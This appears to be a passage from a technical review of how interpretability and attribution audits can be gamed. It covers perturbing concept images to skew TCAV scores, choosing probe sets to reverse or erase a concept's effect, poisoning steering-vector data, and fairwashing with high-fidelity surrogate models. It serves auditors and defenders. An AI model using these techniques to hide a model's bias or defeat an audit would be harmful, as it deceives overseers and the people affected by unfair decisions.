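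Shapley-type valuations involve a similar choice, namely how to measure a model's performance. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) reports that this choice could move between 2% and 5% of examples into or out of the bottom tenth. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), Banzhaf values gave the most stable rankings on nearly every dataset.

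### Corrections and guarantees from other methods

A valid range can still surround an inaccurate influence score. Rubinstein and Hopkins found that scores are imprecise in models with many parameters, where they usually underestimate the effect of removing examples. For logistic regression, their correction divides each score by $1-h$, where $h$ is the example's leverage. If $h$ is 0.8, the true effect of removal is about five times what the influence function predicts. When they added a picture of a car labelled "truck" to a training set, the corrected score was much closer to the real effect of removing it. The full TRAK formula contains a similar correction, but the simplified version that Li and colleagues use leaves it out.

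Research on data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts training data to change a model's behaviour, offers guarantees designed to hold against adversaries. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes an upper and a lower limit for every parameter at each training step, so the final limits enclose every model that the permitted changes to the data could have produced. Each operation takes at most four times as much computation as usual, but the limits are loose because the method treats the parameters independently. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) avoids this looseness for ordinary training procedures by solving an exact optimisation problem. Limits on the parameters should also yield limits on influence scores, since the scores are calculated from the parameters and the data, but nobody appears to have published this.

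*Proofs as Explanations* (2025) replaces scores with a search for a small set of training examples that proves a prediction correct even if up to $b$ of the training examples are corrupted. The proof holds only if the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of rules, which is hard to establish for photographs or text.

Unlike these methods, *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) deals with developers who report false scores. It uses scores to predict how a model would behave if trained on a random subset of the data. The prediction is the sum of the scores of the examples in the subset minus the sum of the scores of the rest. A developer who pays vendors by score could halve its payments by halving every score. Checking the prediction error might not expose this, because an auditor who finds an error of 0.22 doesn't know whether honestly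 computed scores would have given 0.022. The auditor needs to compare the error with the lowest error that any scores could achieve.

Their protocol estimates both, and leaves most of the work to the developer:

1. The auditor sends the developer a long list of random subsets and the random seeds for training on them.
2. The developer trains a model on each subset and returns the models along with its scores.
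3. The auditor retrains a secret selection of these models and rejects everything if any of them differ.
4. From the returned models, the auditor estimates the error of the reported scores and the lowest achievable error, and accepts the scores if the gap is below a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Karchmer and colleagues prove that this works with high probability against a developer with unlimited computing power. The number of models the auditor retrains grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. A tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ requires on the order of 10,000 models. Retraining that many is feasible for a linear classifier but not for a large language model.

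The protocol is much better at catching a developer who cheats everyone than one who favours a single vendor. When each example has a one-half chance of being in each subset, the gap in error equals the sum of the squared errors in the scores. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore lets a single score be wrong by 0.1. If the model's output lies between −1 and 1 and there are 50,000 training examples, the typical (root-mean-square) honest score is at most 0.0045, so a favoured example could receive more than 20 times that amount. Limiting the error in one score to 0.0045 would require a tolerance of about 0.00002 and billions of retrained models.

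The scores also describe the model that honest training would produce, and the developer may release a different one. The developer and the auditor agree on the training data, architecture and training objective beforehand, so the auditor could add the full dataset to the list of subsets, choose the seed, and require the developer to release the resulting model.

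## Altering the example images that define a concept

Guaranteed ranges for influence scores do not protect concept scores, which also depend on the probe set. Analysts often take the few dozen concept images in that set, such as photographs of striped things, from a public collection. Brown and Kvinge (2021) showed in *Brittle Interpretations* that barely visible changes to those photographs can make stripes look much less important to a network that recognises zebras, even when the network and the zebra photographs stay the same.

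Altering the striped photographs changes the CAV, which the analyst uses for every zebra photograph and for any other class tested against stripes, whereas altering one zebra photograph can change only the explanation of that photograph. Research groups that download the same altered collection all get the altered CAV. This is why Brown and Kvinge call the concept images a "single point of failure".

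The paper's example of a motive is sabotage. A classifier for stop signs should respond to red, so an attacker could get a sound model withdrawn by making red look unimportant or blue sky look important. A developer could use the same method to hide a model's reliance on gender or race.

### How small changes turn the CAV

Brown and Kvinge call the concept images tokens and their method a token-pushing attack. (These tokens have nothing to do with the pieces of text that a language model reads.) The attacker picks a hidden layer and a target point $\mu$ in it, then looks for a small change $\delta$ to each concept image $x$ that brings its activations $f(x+\delta)$ as close as possible to the target:

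$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\;\|f(x+\delta)-\mu\|$$

The limit of 8/255 means that no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps, about 3% of the full range. The attacker calculates which way to change each pixel, takes a small step, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this 20 times.

The untargeted attack tries to make the concept look irrelevant by setting $\mu$ to the average activation of 1,000 random photographs. The targeted attack tries to give the concept the same score as a second concept by setting $\mu$ to the average activation of images of that second concept.

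In the two-unit layer from earlier, the gradient of the zebra output was $(1,-1)$. Suppose the CAV is the mean activation of the striped photographs minus that of the random ones, and equals $(2,1)$. The sensitivity is then $2-1=1$, and the TCAV score is 1. If the untargeted attack closes 80% of the gap in both units, the CAV becomes $(0.4,0.2)$. It is shorter but points the same way, so the TCAV score is still 1. If the attack closes 80% of the gap in the first unit but only 20% in the second, the CAV becomes $(0.4,0.8)$, the sensitivity is $-0.4$, and the TCAV score falls to 0.

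The untargeted attack therefore turns the CAV by moving the images further in some directions than in others. An attack that closed the whole gap between the two groups of images would leave the classifier unable to tell them apart. The resulting CAV would be arbitrary, and Kim and colleagues' significance test should reject it. That rejection would also suit an attacker who wants stripes to look irrelevant.

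The targeted attack moves a concept's example images in a chosen direction. Suppose that corgi photographs lie $(1,2)$ away from random ones, honeycombed textures lie $(3,1)$ away, and the honeycomb output has the gradient $(1,-1)$. The sensitivity is then $-1$ for corgis and 2 for honeycombed textures. Moving the corgi photographs halfway towards the textures puts them at $(2,1.5)$ and raises their sensitivity to 0.5. The sign changes a third of the way to the textures.

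The attacker must be able to edit the concept images and must have a network trained on the same data as the network under study. The attacker doesn't need the non-concept photographs, the photographs of the class, or knowledge of which explanation method the analyst will use.

### Stripes, scales and corgis

The main experiments used InceptionV1, an image network trained on ImageNet. Each concept had 40 images from ImageNet or a public collection of textures. Brown and Kvinge fitted each CAV 70 times, each time with a different set of 50 random non-concept photographs. They reported a magnitude score, the average of $S(x)$ over the photographs that the network labels as the class, instead of the usual TCAV score.

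The table gives the magnitude score of stripes for zebras in four layers, from earlier to later.

| Striped images | mixed3a | mixed3b | mixed4a | mixed4b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| With random noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Attack aimed at the measured layer | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Most effective attack aimed elsewhere | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

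Brown and Kvinge tried seven versions of the attack, six aimed at hidden layers and one at the network's final outputs. Every version lowered the score in all four measured layers, to between 0.17 and 0.44, so an attacker doesn't need to know which layer the analyst will examine. Aiming at the measured layer was never the most effective choice, but it still lowered the score by more than half in three of the four layers.

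These falls are hard to translate into ordinary TCAV scores. If $S(x)$ fell from 0.69 to 0.29 on every zebra photograph, it would still be positive on all of them, and the ordinary score would stay at 1. But the network's gradients haven't changed, so for a CAV of fixed length, the fall shows that the CAV has turned away from the direction that matters for zebras. The 95% confidence intervals, at most about ±0.1, account only for the choice of non-concept photographs. A different set of 40 striped images might give different results.

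The strength of the alteration also seems to matter. In an earlier version of the experiment, Brown and Kvinge allowed changes of only 4/255 and used 35 concept images. Attacks aimed at the measured layer lowered the score by 0.40 at mixed3b and by 0.29 at mixed4b but had no clear effect at mixed3a or mixed4a. Several other details changed between the versions, so the larger limit may not be the only reason for the later version's stronger results.

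Even at 8/255, the effect was uneven. When Brown and Kvinge altered the images for "scaly", the concept became less important for all the kinds of snake they tested, but for green snakes the score fell a long way at mixed4a and hardly moved at mixed3b. They also attacked a ResNet-18 network trained on photographs of 200 bird species, using concepts such as a needle-shaped bill or red plumage. Those scores also changed significantly, but the published plot covers only three concepts and one species, Brewer's blackbird.

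In the targeted attack from *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge altered images of corgis, dumbbells and bubbly textures to move their activations towards the average activation of honeycombed textures. This raised all three concepts' scores for the class "honeycomb" in all six layers tested. An analyst who trusted the images would conclude that the network uses the corgi concept to identify honeycombs.

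Some analysts compare two concepts by using images of one as the non-concept examples for the other. This comparison also failed. With unaltered images, stripes ranked above dots and zigzags in importance for zebras, but after an untargeted attack on the striped images, dots ranked above stripes in every layer shown.

### How much ordinary noise does

Random noise also changes the scores, as the second row of the table shows. In three layers, it lowered the scores by at most 0.08, far less than the attack did. At mixed3b, however, noise alone lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.62, more than half of the drop to 0.39 under the attack aimed at that layer.

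This probably happened because only the concept images were noisy. A classifier can then separate the two groups partly by their graininess, which tilts its CAV from stripes towards graininess. Adding the same noise to the non-concept photographs would be an easy test. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) similarly alters both groups of images before fitting, to make CAVs more robust. But it measures robustness by how consistently a CAV retrieves images of its concept, not by how well the CAV resists an attacker.

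Brown and Kvinge conclude that natural differences between the concept images and the training images may also distort the scores. Heavy compression or a different camera might be enough. This makes deliberate tampering harder to prove, because someone who supplied altered images could blame the distorted scores on image quality.

Noise explains even more of the results for faceted feature visualisation, the other method they attacked. To show what a hidden unit responds to, this method changes a picture until it strongly activates the unit, using a CAV to steer the picture towards a chosen concept. Brown and Kvinge generated pictures for 1,760 units and measured the average distance between sets of pictures made in different ways.

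| Pictures made with | Distance from first clean set | Distance from second clean set |
|---|---|---|
| The other clean set of striped images | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| No concept at all | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Noisy striped images | 1.21 | 1.14 |
| Attacked striped images | 1.39 | 1.34 |

The attack clearly changed the pictures by more than they normally vary between runs, but noise changed them nearly as much. The pictures from attacked images and those from noisy images were only 0.36 apart. The experiment is therefore good evidence that faceted visualisation is fragile, but much weaker evidence that a carefully designed attack changes the pictures more than noise does.

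### Other networks and visual checks

An attacker may not have access to the network that the analyst will study. Brown and Kvinge altered striped images using InceptionV1, then measured the stripe score of two networks with different designs, MobileNetV2 and a vision transformer. The score fell significantly in all three MobileNetV2 layers tested and in all five of the transformer's blocks except block 4. Part of this drop may again be due to noise, since a perturbation that acts only as noise in another network could still lower its score.

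In the earlier version with weaker changes, the attack transferred less well. On ResNet-18 it lowered the score considerably in the first block and less in the third, and it seemed to have no effect in the other two. All of these networks were trained on ImageNet, so the results don't show what happens when the analyst's network was trained on different data.

Kim and colleagues had suggested two checks, one of which was meant to detect altered inputs. They altered images so that a network mistook them for zebras, and found that the stripe scores of these images were distributed differently from those of real zebras. They proposed using such a difference as a warning that inputs had been altered. But the scores are measured against the striped example images, so the check can't be relied on once someone has altered those.

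The other check is to generate a picture that strongly activates the CAV and see whether it looks like the concept. Brown and Kvinge tried this with attacked CAVs for stripes, honeycombs and scales. The pictures had unnatural colours but still resembled the concepts, so a person would probably approve the CAVs. Evidently, a CAV can still produce a recognisable picture of its concept even when it has lost much of its effect on the class output.

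If an attacker altered the images after publication, comparing the files with the original copies would reveal the changes. If the publisher altered them, the analyst needs images from another source. Taking 40 new photographs of striped things is easy, but collecting 40 suitable medical scans may be much harder.

### Combining the CAVs of several layers

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, proposed a partial defence, although their main purpose was to stop scores from varying between layers. On GoogleNet, another name for the InceptionV1 design, the TCAV score of dots for zebras had a standard deviation of 0.22 across layers. Their method replaces the separate CAVs with a single pooled one, in four steps:

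1. A small network for each layer compresses that layer's CAVs to a common length.
2. Another network learns to bring the compressed CAVs of the same concept closer together and to keep them away from CAVs fitted on random images.
3. A third network merges them into one vector. Its training rewards similar TCAV scores across layers and penalises departures from the original CAVs.
4. The method converts the merged vector back into a CAV for each layer and calculates the TCAV score as usual.

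He and colleagues tested this by using the targeted attack to push dotted images towards striped ones in one late layer, mixed5a. They used the usual TCAV score, so the result also covers what the magnitude scores left out.

| Score of dots for zebras | Before | After | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate CAVs, attacked layer | 0.52 | 0.96 | 85% |
| Pooled CAV, attacked layer | 0.38 | 0.49 | 28% |
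| Separate CAVs, mean over layers | 0.46 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Pooled CAV, mean over layers | 0.37 | 0.53 | 43% |

With separate CAVs, the attack changed the result at the attacked layer from almost no effect of dots to dots favouring the zebra output on nearly every photograph. Pooling prevented most of that change. It prevented less of the change in the mean over layers, which still rose by 43%, from well below the neutral value of 0.5 to slightly above it.

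Comparing dots with real stripes better shows what an analyst would conclude. With separate CAVs, the attack brought the dots' mean score to 0.75, almost level with the 0.78 for unaltered stripes. With pooled CAVs, the attacked dots scored 0.53 and stripes 0.70, so the analyst would still see that stripes mattered more, though the difference was about half what it had been before the attack.

This case covers only one concept, one class and one network, and the attack was not designed to defeat pooling. He and colleagues expect pooling to help because an attack on a specific layer affects only part of the combined result. But Brown and Kvinge's attacks affected every layer they measured. An attacker who knew about the defence could also minimise the distance to the target in several layers at once, and nobody appears to have tested pooling against such an attack.

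Pooling also assumes that the layers should agree. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) found that CAVs can be inconsistent across layers, meaning that no pair of concept vectors in two layers has the same effect when added to the activations. Some of the variation that pooling removes may therefore be real. When He and colleagues left out the terms that preserve the original CAVs, the scores of stripes for zebras collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer, which made them very stable but left them with no information about stripes.

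### Concepts defined by text

Concept scores for language models depend on examples in the same way. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022) applied TCAV to a classifier of toxic language, using sets of example texts to define each concept. No published work appears to have tested the token-pushing attack on such texts. Words don't allow changes as fine as 3% of a colour range, but this may offer little protection. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that changing one word or word fragment in the text under analysis could greatly alter which concepts a popular interpretability tool detected, while the language model's own activations changed little.

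The closest experiment to altering a concept's example images tested steering, in which a developer adds a direction to a language model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behaviour such as power-seeking. Developers usually compute this direction like a difference-of-means CAV, from responses with and without the behaviour. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted part of the 800 pairs of responses used to compute each direction, for six behaviours and three open-weight models. Steering still mostly worked with 10–20% of the pairs corrupted, but could fail badly beyond that.

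They measured steering, so the effect on a TCAV score has to be worked out. Swapping the labels of a random 20% of the pairs shortens the direction to about 60% of its length without turning it. This weakens steering but leaves the TCAV score unchanged. Replacing pairs with examples of a second behaviour does turn the direction. If the two behaviours' directions are equal in length and at right angles, replacing 20% of the pairs turns the direction by 14 degrees, and replacing 40% turns it by 34 degrees.

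Anderson and colleagues could often repair the damage with a robust mean, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre of the group. It worked less consistently when the second behaviour resembled the first. It would probably do little against token pushing, because that attack alters every concept example in a similar way, leaving no unaltered majority to make the altered examples stand out. The same difficulty arises when a manipulator only chooses which examples to include, without editing any. The manipulator can also choose the non-concept examples, and *Concept activation vectors* points out that CAVs can depend strongly on these too.

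## Choosing the probe set that gives the wanted concept score

A developer can change a concept score without editing any photographs. Every CAV compares concept examples with non-concept examples, so the result depends on both groups, and the developer can fill either one with genuine pictures. The difference-of-means CAV keeps its TCAV score when a developer rescales the network's weights, but it has no such resistance to the choice of pictures. If $g$ is the gradient of the class output, its sensitivity is

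$$S=g\cdot\bar a_{\text{concept}}-g\cdot\bar a_{\text{non-concept}}$$

Suppose the zebra output has the gradient $(1,2)$ and the striped photographs have average activations of $(3,1)$, so their dot product is 5. If the non-concept photographs average $(1,1)$, their dot product with the gradient is 3 and the sensitivity is $5-3=+2$. If a different set averages $(2,2)$, the dot product is 6 and the sensitivity is $5-6=-1$. If the gradient is the same for every zebra photograph, switching to the second set lowers the TCAV score from 1 to 0, although the network, the striped photographs and the zebra photographs haven't changed.

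The class output is usually a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a constant, so the sensitivity in that layer is the average zebra output on the striped photographs minus the average zebra output on the non-concept photographs. A developer can therefore make stripes seem to count against "zebra" by choosing non-concept photographs, perhaps of horses on a savannah, that have a higher average zebra output than the photographs of striped shirts and flags.

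Random photographs, the usual choice, can also mislead. Suppose a network rates job applicants from their photographs. It gives men an average of 5 and women an average of 3, and it gives 1 to random pictures of furniture and landscapes. Compared with the random pictures, the concept "woman" has a sensitivity of $+2$ and a TCAV score of 1, so being a woman seems to help. Compared with photographs of men, it has a sensitivity of $-2$ and a score of 0. An auditor checking for discrimination needs the comparison with men, but a developer could defend the comparison with random pictures as standard practice.

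A developer may prefer to make a concept look irrelevant. In the zebra example, taking a share $p$ of the non-concept photographs from the second set gives an average sensitivity of $2-3p$, which is zero at $p=2/3$. At that share, each random draw gives a slightly positive or negative sensitivity, so the TCAV score is 1 in about half of the runs and 0 in the rest. The average is close to 0.5, so an analyst who follows Kim and colleagues in reporting only significant concepts will leave stripes out.

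A classifier CAV depends on the spread of the photographs' activations as well as their average. Fisher's discriminant, a standard linear classifier, multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of a matrix describing how the activations vary within the groups. With the first non-concept set, the difference of means is $(2,0)$. If the two activations have equal variances but a correlation of 0.8 within the groups, the CAV points along $(2,-1.6)$ and the sensitivity becomes negative. A developer could therefore keep the non-concept average at $(1,1)$ and still reverse the score by picking photographs in which the activations rise and fall together. Pahde and colleagues produced the same tilt with background noise, whereas here the developer would produce it through the choice of photographs.

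### The CAV as a random vector

*Concept activation vectors* sets out how a CAV depends on the distributions that the examples come from. The examples are random samples, so the CAV is a random vector. Let the activations of concept and non-concept examples have means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_n$ and covariances $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_n$, and let the analyst draw $n_c$ and $n_n$ examples. The difference-of-means CAV then has

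$$\mathbb{E}[v]=\mu_c-\mu_n,\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(v)=\frac{\Sigma_c}{n_c}+\frac{\Sigma_n}{n_n}$$

Drawing more examples reduces the covariance of the estimated concept activation vector (CAV) but doesn't change its mean. If the developer picks a non-concept distribution whose mean is shifted by some vector, the expected CAV shifts by the same vector in the opposite direction, however many examples the analyst draws.

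Two other methods give almost the same direction as the difference of means. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) uses the arrow from the average activation of the whole probe set to the concept average. With equal numbers of concept and non-concept examples, this arrow is exactly half the difference of means. Ridge regression with a very strong penalty also approaches the direction of the difference of means. Since only the direction of the CAV affects the TCAV score, all three methods should give nearly the same score. An auditor who insists on one of them therefore gets no extra protection against a deliberately chosen non-concept set.

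Equal group sizes matter for ridge regression because the paper's version has no constant term. With a very strong penalty, the regression's direction is the sum of the concept activations minus the sum of the non-concept activations. With 50 photographs in each group, the zebra example still has a positive sensitivity. Adding another 50 non-concept photographs with the same average of $(1,1)$ changes the difference between the sums from $(100,0)$ to $(50,-50)$, which makes the sensitivity negative. Fitting a constant term removes this effect.

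The paper also demonstrates an attack that searches for a vector directly instead of choosing examples. For each class, the attacker picks a sign that the sensitivities should avoid, and an optimiser looks for a vector that minimises the number of sensitivities with that sign. The printed objective multiplies the vector by activations, whereas the sensitivity formula uses gradients, which is presumably a slip in the notation. The paper illustrates the attack on three classes of CIFAR-10 at one layer of a ResNet-18, where different choices of signs clearly change the sensitivities.

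The optimiser changes the CAV directly in the hidden layer, without searching for photographs that would produce the new vector, and the objective doesn't keep the vector close to any concept. The attack therefore shows that vectors with the wanted scores exist, but not how often a developer could obtain one from real photographs. The paper presents the attack as a worst case and leaves a general study of robustness to future work.

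Obtaining an exact direction $v$ would probably be hard. The non-concept average would have to lie on the line that starts at the concept average and runs opposite to $v$, and there may be no set of real photographs with such an average. Reversing the sign for a single class is much easier. In the last hidden layer, any set with a higher average output for that class than the concept photographs is enough, and each additional class adds one more such condition.

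### How much real probe sets disagree

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, provides the best evidence on real collections. They explained one scene classifier using two public collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, and fitted a CAV on each collection for each of 32 concepts. The average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for each concept was below 0.1, which means they were almost at right angles on average. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

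Both sets of CAVs recognised their concepts well. On average, a photograph with the concept scored higher than one without it 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. Analysts often judge a CAV's quality by its accuracy, and here two nearly unrelated directions for the same concept would both have passed that check.

The results of other explanation methods also depended on the probe set. When Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted the network's output from the labelled concepts, the most important concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. NetDissect, which names hidden units after the concepts that activate them, gave very different names with the two sets to 60 of the 123 units they compared. For example, it labelled unit 239 a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

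These results don't isolate the effect of the non-concept photographs, because the concept photographs changed too. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the directions of the CAVs but did not report how much the TCAV scores changed, and two CAVs at right angles can still give sensitivities with the same sign.

Some concepts also seem to be poor explanations whichever collection the analyst uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the features of an image network and measured how well they learned each concept, adjusting for how common it was. The median score, where higher is better, was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes they are supposed to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, the medians were 2.3% and 65.9%. One method explained "bathroom" (43.3%) by "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%), "countertop" (12.6%), "bathtub" (11.1%) and "screen door"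 (9.6%). A network seems unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first recognising screen doors. A CAV for a concept that the network barely represents presumably picks up whatever else distinguishes the two groups of photographs, which gives the person who chose them more control.

Even two random draws from one collection can give quite different CAVs. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared 60 concept photographs with 30 random sets of 60 ImageNet photographs. Between random sets, the CAVs from a support vector machine had average cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the network, while FastCAV's had 0.60 to 0.83. Some of the difference comes from randomness in training the support vector machine. FastCAV is also steadier because the concept photographs stay the same and only the overall average moves, but any deliberate change to the non-concept set still shifts that average.

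*Adversarial TCAV* used a CAV for "tail" to retrieve pictures of cats. Across 50 random seeds with a VGG16 network, the share of cat pictures retrieved ranged from 18% to 86%, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points. The non-concept examples were random noise instead of photographs, and the figures measure retrieval, not variation in the TCAV score. With the paper's more robust CAVs, the standard deviation fell to 6.4 points.

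*Explaining Explainability* comes closer to isolating the effect of the non-concept set in a medical case, which fitted CAVs for clinical concepts such as regular and irregular vascular structures in a melanoma-detection network. With random skin photographs as the non-concept set, the CAV classifiers were only 50–65% accurate. Using photographs that experts had labelled as lacking the structure raised accuracy to 60–75%, but concepts with opposite meanings then often had the most similar CAVs.

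The shared comparison set probably causes this similarity. Suppose "regular" photographs average $(1,0)$ and "irregular" ones average $(-1,0)$. If the comparison photographs average $(0,0)$, the two CAVs point in opposite directions. If the comparison photographs instead lack the vascular structure and average $(0,-2)$, the CAVs become $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Both CAVs then mostly represent the presence of some vascular structure.

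In the melanoma network, however, the TCAV scores looked similar with either non-concept set. This is evidence, though from only one network, that changing the non-concept set does not always change the conclusion. The agreement gives an auditor little reassurance, because scores can agree even when neither CAV represents its concept, and *Explaining Explainability* concludes that neither set of clinical CAVs gives meaningful scores.

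The choice of concept examples had a clearer effect in a test with synthetic images. The network had to recognise striped triangles on the left of the image. The TCAV score for stripes was high when the concept examples had stripes on the left, but when the stripes were on the right, the score often didn't differ significantly from those of random CAVs. A developer who supplied only examples with stripes on the right could truthfully say that every example contained stripes and that the network showed no significant sensitivity to them.

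### Why repeating the test does not help

The significance test of Kim and colleagues draws new non-concept photographs for each run, but they all come from one pool, so the test cannot detect whether that pool was chosen to produce the wanted score.

Suppose a collection contains 20,000 photographs whose values of $g\cdot a$ follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. In the last layer, $g\cdot a$ is the zebra output without its constant. The striped photographs still average 5. An honest analyst draws 50 photographs at random for each run, so the non-concept average is 3, give or take 0.3, and the sensitivity is positive in practically every run. The developer instead offers only the 1,000 photographs with the highest values as the pool. These average about 7.1, so the sensitivity is about $-2.1$ in every run.

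The honest analyst's 500 runs all give a TCAV score of 1, and the 500 runs on the developer's pool all give 0. Both results are as consistent and as far from 0.5 as possible, so checking for those properties wouldn't reveal the selection. Comparing the scores with those of random CAVs, as *Explaining Explainability* does, wouldn't reveal it either if the random CAVs also come from the developer's pool.

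Wenkmann and Garreau give the general reason. As the number of random examples grows, the CAV converges to a limit that depends on the distribution of those examples. For a stable score, they recommend averaging over several runs with a modest number of random examples each. This removes noise, but the average still converges to the score for whichever pool the analyst was given.

More runs can make even a small bias look convincing. Suppose a slightly biased pool gives TCAV scores with an average of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1. After 10 runs, the average is only 0.6 standard errors from 0.5, which is not statistically significant. After 500 runs, it is 4.5 standard errors away, and the concept passes the test. With 50 photographs per run and a pool of 1,000, the 500 runs use each photograph about 25 times. The extra runs make the estimate for this pool more precise but add no information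 about photographs outside it.

### When a different pool is justified

An auditor can't simply forbid unusual pools, because different questions call for different comparisons.

| Non-concept examples | Reason for using them | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random photographs from the training data | Cheap, and similar to what the network has seen | "Woman" may be compared mostly with objects |
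| Examples of rival concepts, such as dots and meshes for stripes | Separates related concepts | The score may change with the choice of rivals |
| Examples that experts label as lacking the concept | The pictures are otherwise similar | Opposite concepts may look alike |
| Random noise | No photographs needed | The CAV may partly mean "a photograph, not noise" |

Kim and colleagues themselves proposed comparing a concept with rival concepts, and called the resulting vectors relative CAVs. They pointed out that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs, so comparing them directly can reveal finer differences.

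The same question arises with language models. Wenkmann and Garreau tested a BERT-based sentiment classifier and a small chat model, SmolLM2, using concepts they defined with hand-picked positive, negative and neutral adjectives. If an analyst compares a list of positive adjectives with whole film reviews, the CAV may partly separate lists from prose. Neutral adjectives would be a fairer comparison for measuring the effect of positive sentiment, while random reviews would match the training data better.

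A careful choice of pictures can't always separate two concepts, because the network may have learned them together. *Explaining Explainability* trained a network on synthetic pictures in which triangles were the only red shapes. The concept "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class wasn't defined by colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably didn't rely on red. A developer could cite this result to dismiss an unwelcome score for gender as a side effect of some related concept, and the score alone wouldn't show whether that was true.

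### Fixing and reporting the pools

As with the settings for influence scores, the simplest remedy is to fix the pools in advance by specifying the collections and the sampling method in an audit plan. This helps only if the developer hasn't chosen the collections after private trials. Such trials are quick with FastCAV, which takes 1.1 seconds per CAV on average on a ResNet50, compared with 135 seconds for a support vector machine. At that rate, a developer could try 1,000 pools in about 18 minutes instead of 38 hours.

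The same speed lets an auditor calculate scores for many pools and publish them all. With difference-of-means CAVs in the last hidden layer, the auditor could also publish the average class output for each group of pictures. In the job applicant example, these averages would be 5 for men, 3 for women and 1 for furniture and landscapes. Anyone could then make the comparison they cared about, and the developer couldn't hide the difference between men and women by choosing another baseline. In earlier layers, where the gradient varies between inputs, the auditor would need to publish $g\cdot\bar a$ for each input and each group.

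When pools disagree, the auditor has to check what each one compares before suspecting manipulation. A developer who claims that a concept has no effect should be able to show this for every relevant pool in the plan. For a claim about gender, photographs of men and women in similar clothes and settings would be relevant, but pictures of furniture would not. This rule makes it much harder to pass by choosing one convenient pool, but an honest developer could also fail if a pool differs from the concept pictures in something unrelated, such as lighting.

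The auditor can also collect its own pictures of both kinds. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 examples per concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using pictures that resemble the network's training data, but acknowledge that few large collections have concept labels. In the melanoma case, an auditor without expert labels would have had only the random skin photographs, and with those the classifiers for some clinical concepts did no better than guessing.

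## Auditing a developer who supplies the explanation

The advice to fix the pools of pictures in advance and publish the scores for all of them depends on someone other than the developer being able to check the results. But one company may train the model, choose the explanation method, calculate the scores and write the report. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations supplied this way are of very little use as evidence.

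Explanations can be used in cooperative contexts, where everyone wants to understand the model, or in adversarial ones, where interests conflict. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan wants an explanation that the applicant can't use to contest the refusal.

The bank doesn't have to lie, because many different explanations are defensible. Using a dataset of German loan applicants, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been higher". The bank can pick the one it likes. On another dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP, a method that scores each input feature, could explain the same prediction quite differently for the two models. On a third dataset, the SHAP explanations of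 a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a classifier trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues argue that checking the explanations doesn't make them useful for an audit. An examiner has to query the model to find out whether an explanation has anything to do with it, but with that access the examiner can directly measure how often the model refuses women and men, and no longer needs the explanation. An examiner with the source code and training data can rule out crude tampering, but will struggle to argue that a well-performing network should have had different settings.

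Their argument concerns feature-based explanations of single decisions, but most of it also applies to influence and concept scores. They say the developer chooses the explanation method, its parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and the reference data, and the developer has similar choices with these scores. But their premise that no correct explanation exists fits influence scores less well. An influence score estimates the result of retraining without the example, and someone with the data can do that retraining. The result may depend on where retraining starts, but the developer doesn't control the result.

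### Faithful explanations of unfair models

Fairwashing means explaining an unfair model in a way that makes it look fair. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) studied explanations in which a simple model, such as a logistic regression, imitates a complex one. The usual measure of quality is fidelity, the share of people for whom the two models make the same decision.

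An imitation of a model can have high fidelity and still conceal a large gap in approval rates. Suppose a model approves 150 of 500 men and 70 of 500 women, a gap of 16 percentage points. An imitation that makes the same decisions, except that it approves 40 more women, has a fidelity of 96% and a gap of only 8 points. If it approves 80 more women, its fidelity is still 92% and the gap disappears. Hiding a gap takes fewer changed decisions when the group is small. If a group makes up a tenth of all applicants, disagreement on 1% of applicants can hide a gap of 10 points.

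Using four measures of unfairness, Aïvodji and colleagues looked for logistic regressions that were less than half as unfair as the models they imitated. The table gives the range of gaps in positive predictions across four types of complex model, and a lower bound on the fidelity of the imitations.

| Dataset | Groups | Gap in the complex models | Fidelity above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Women, men | 16–17 points | 92% |
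| Marketing | Aged 30–60, others | 9–10 points | 96% |
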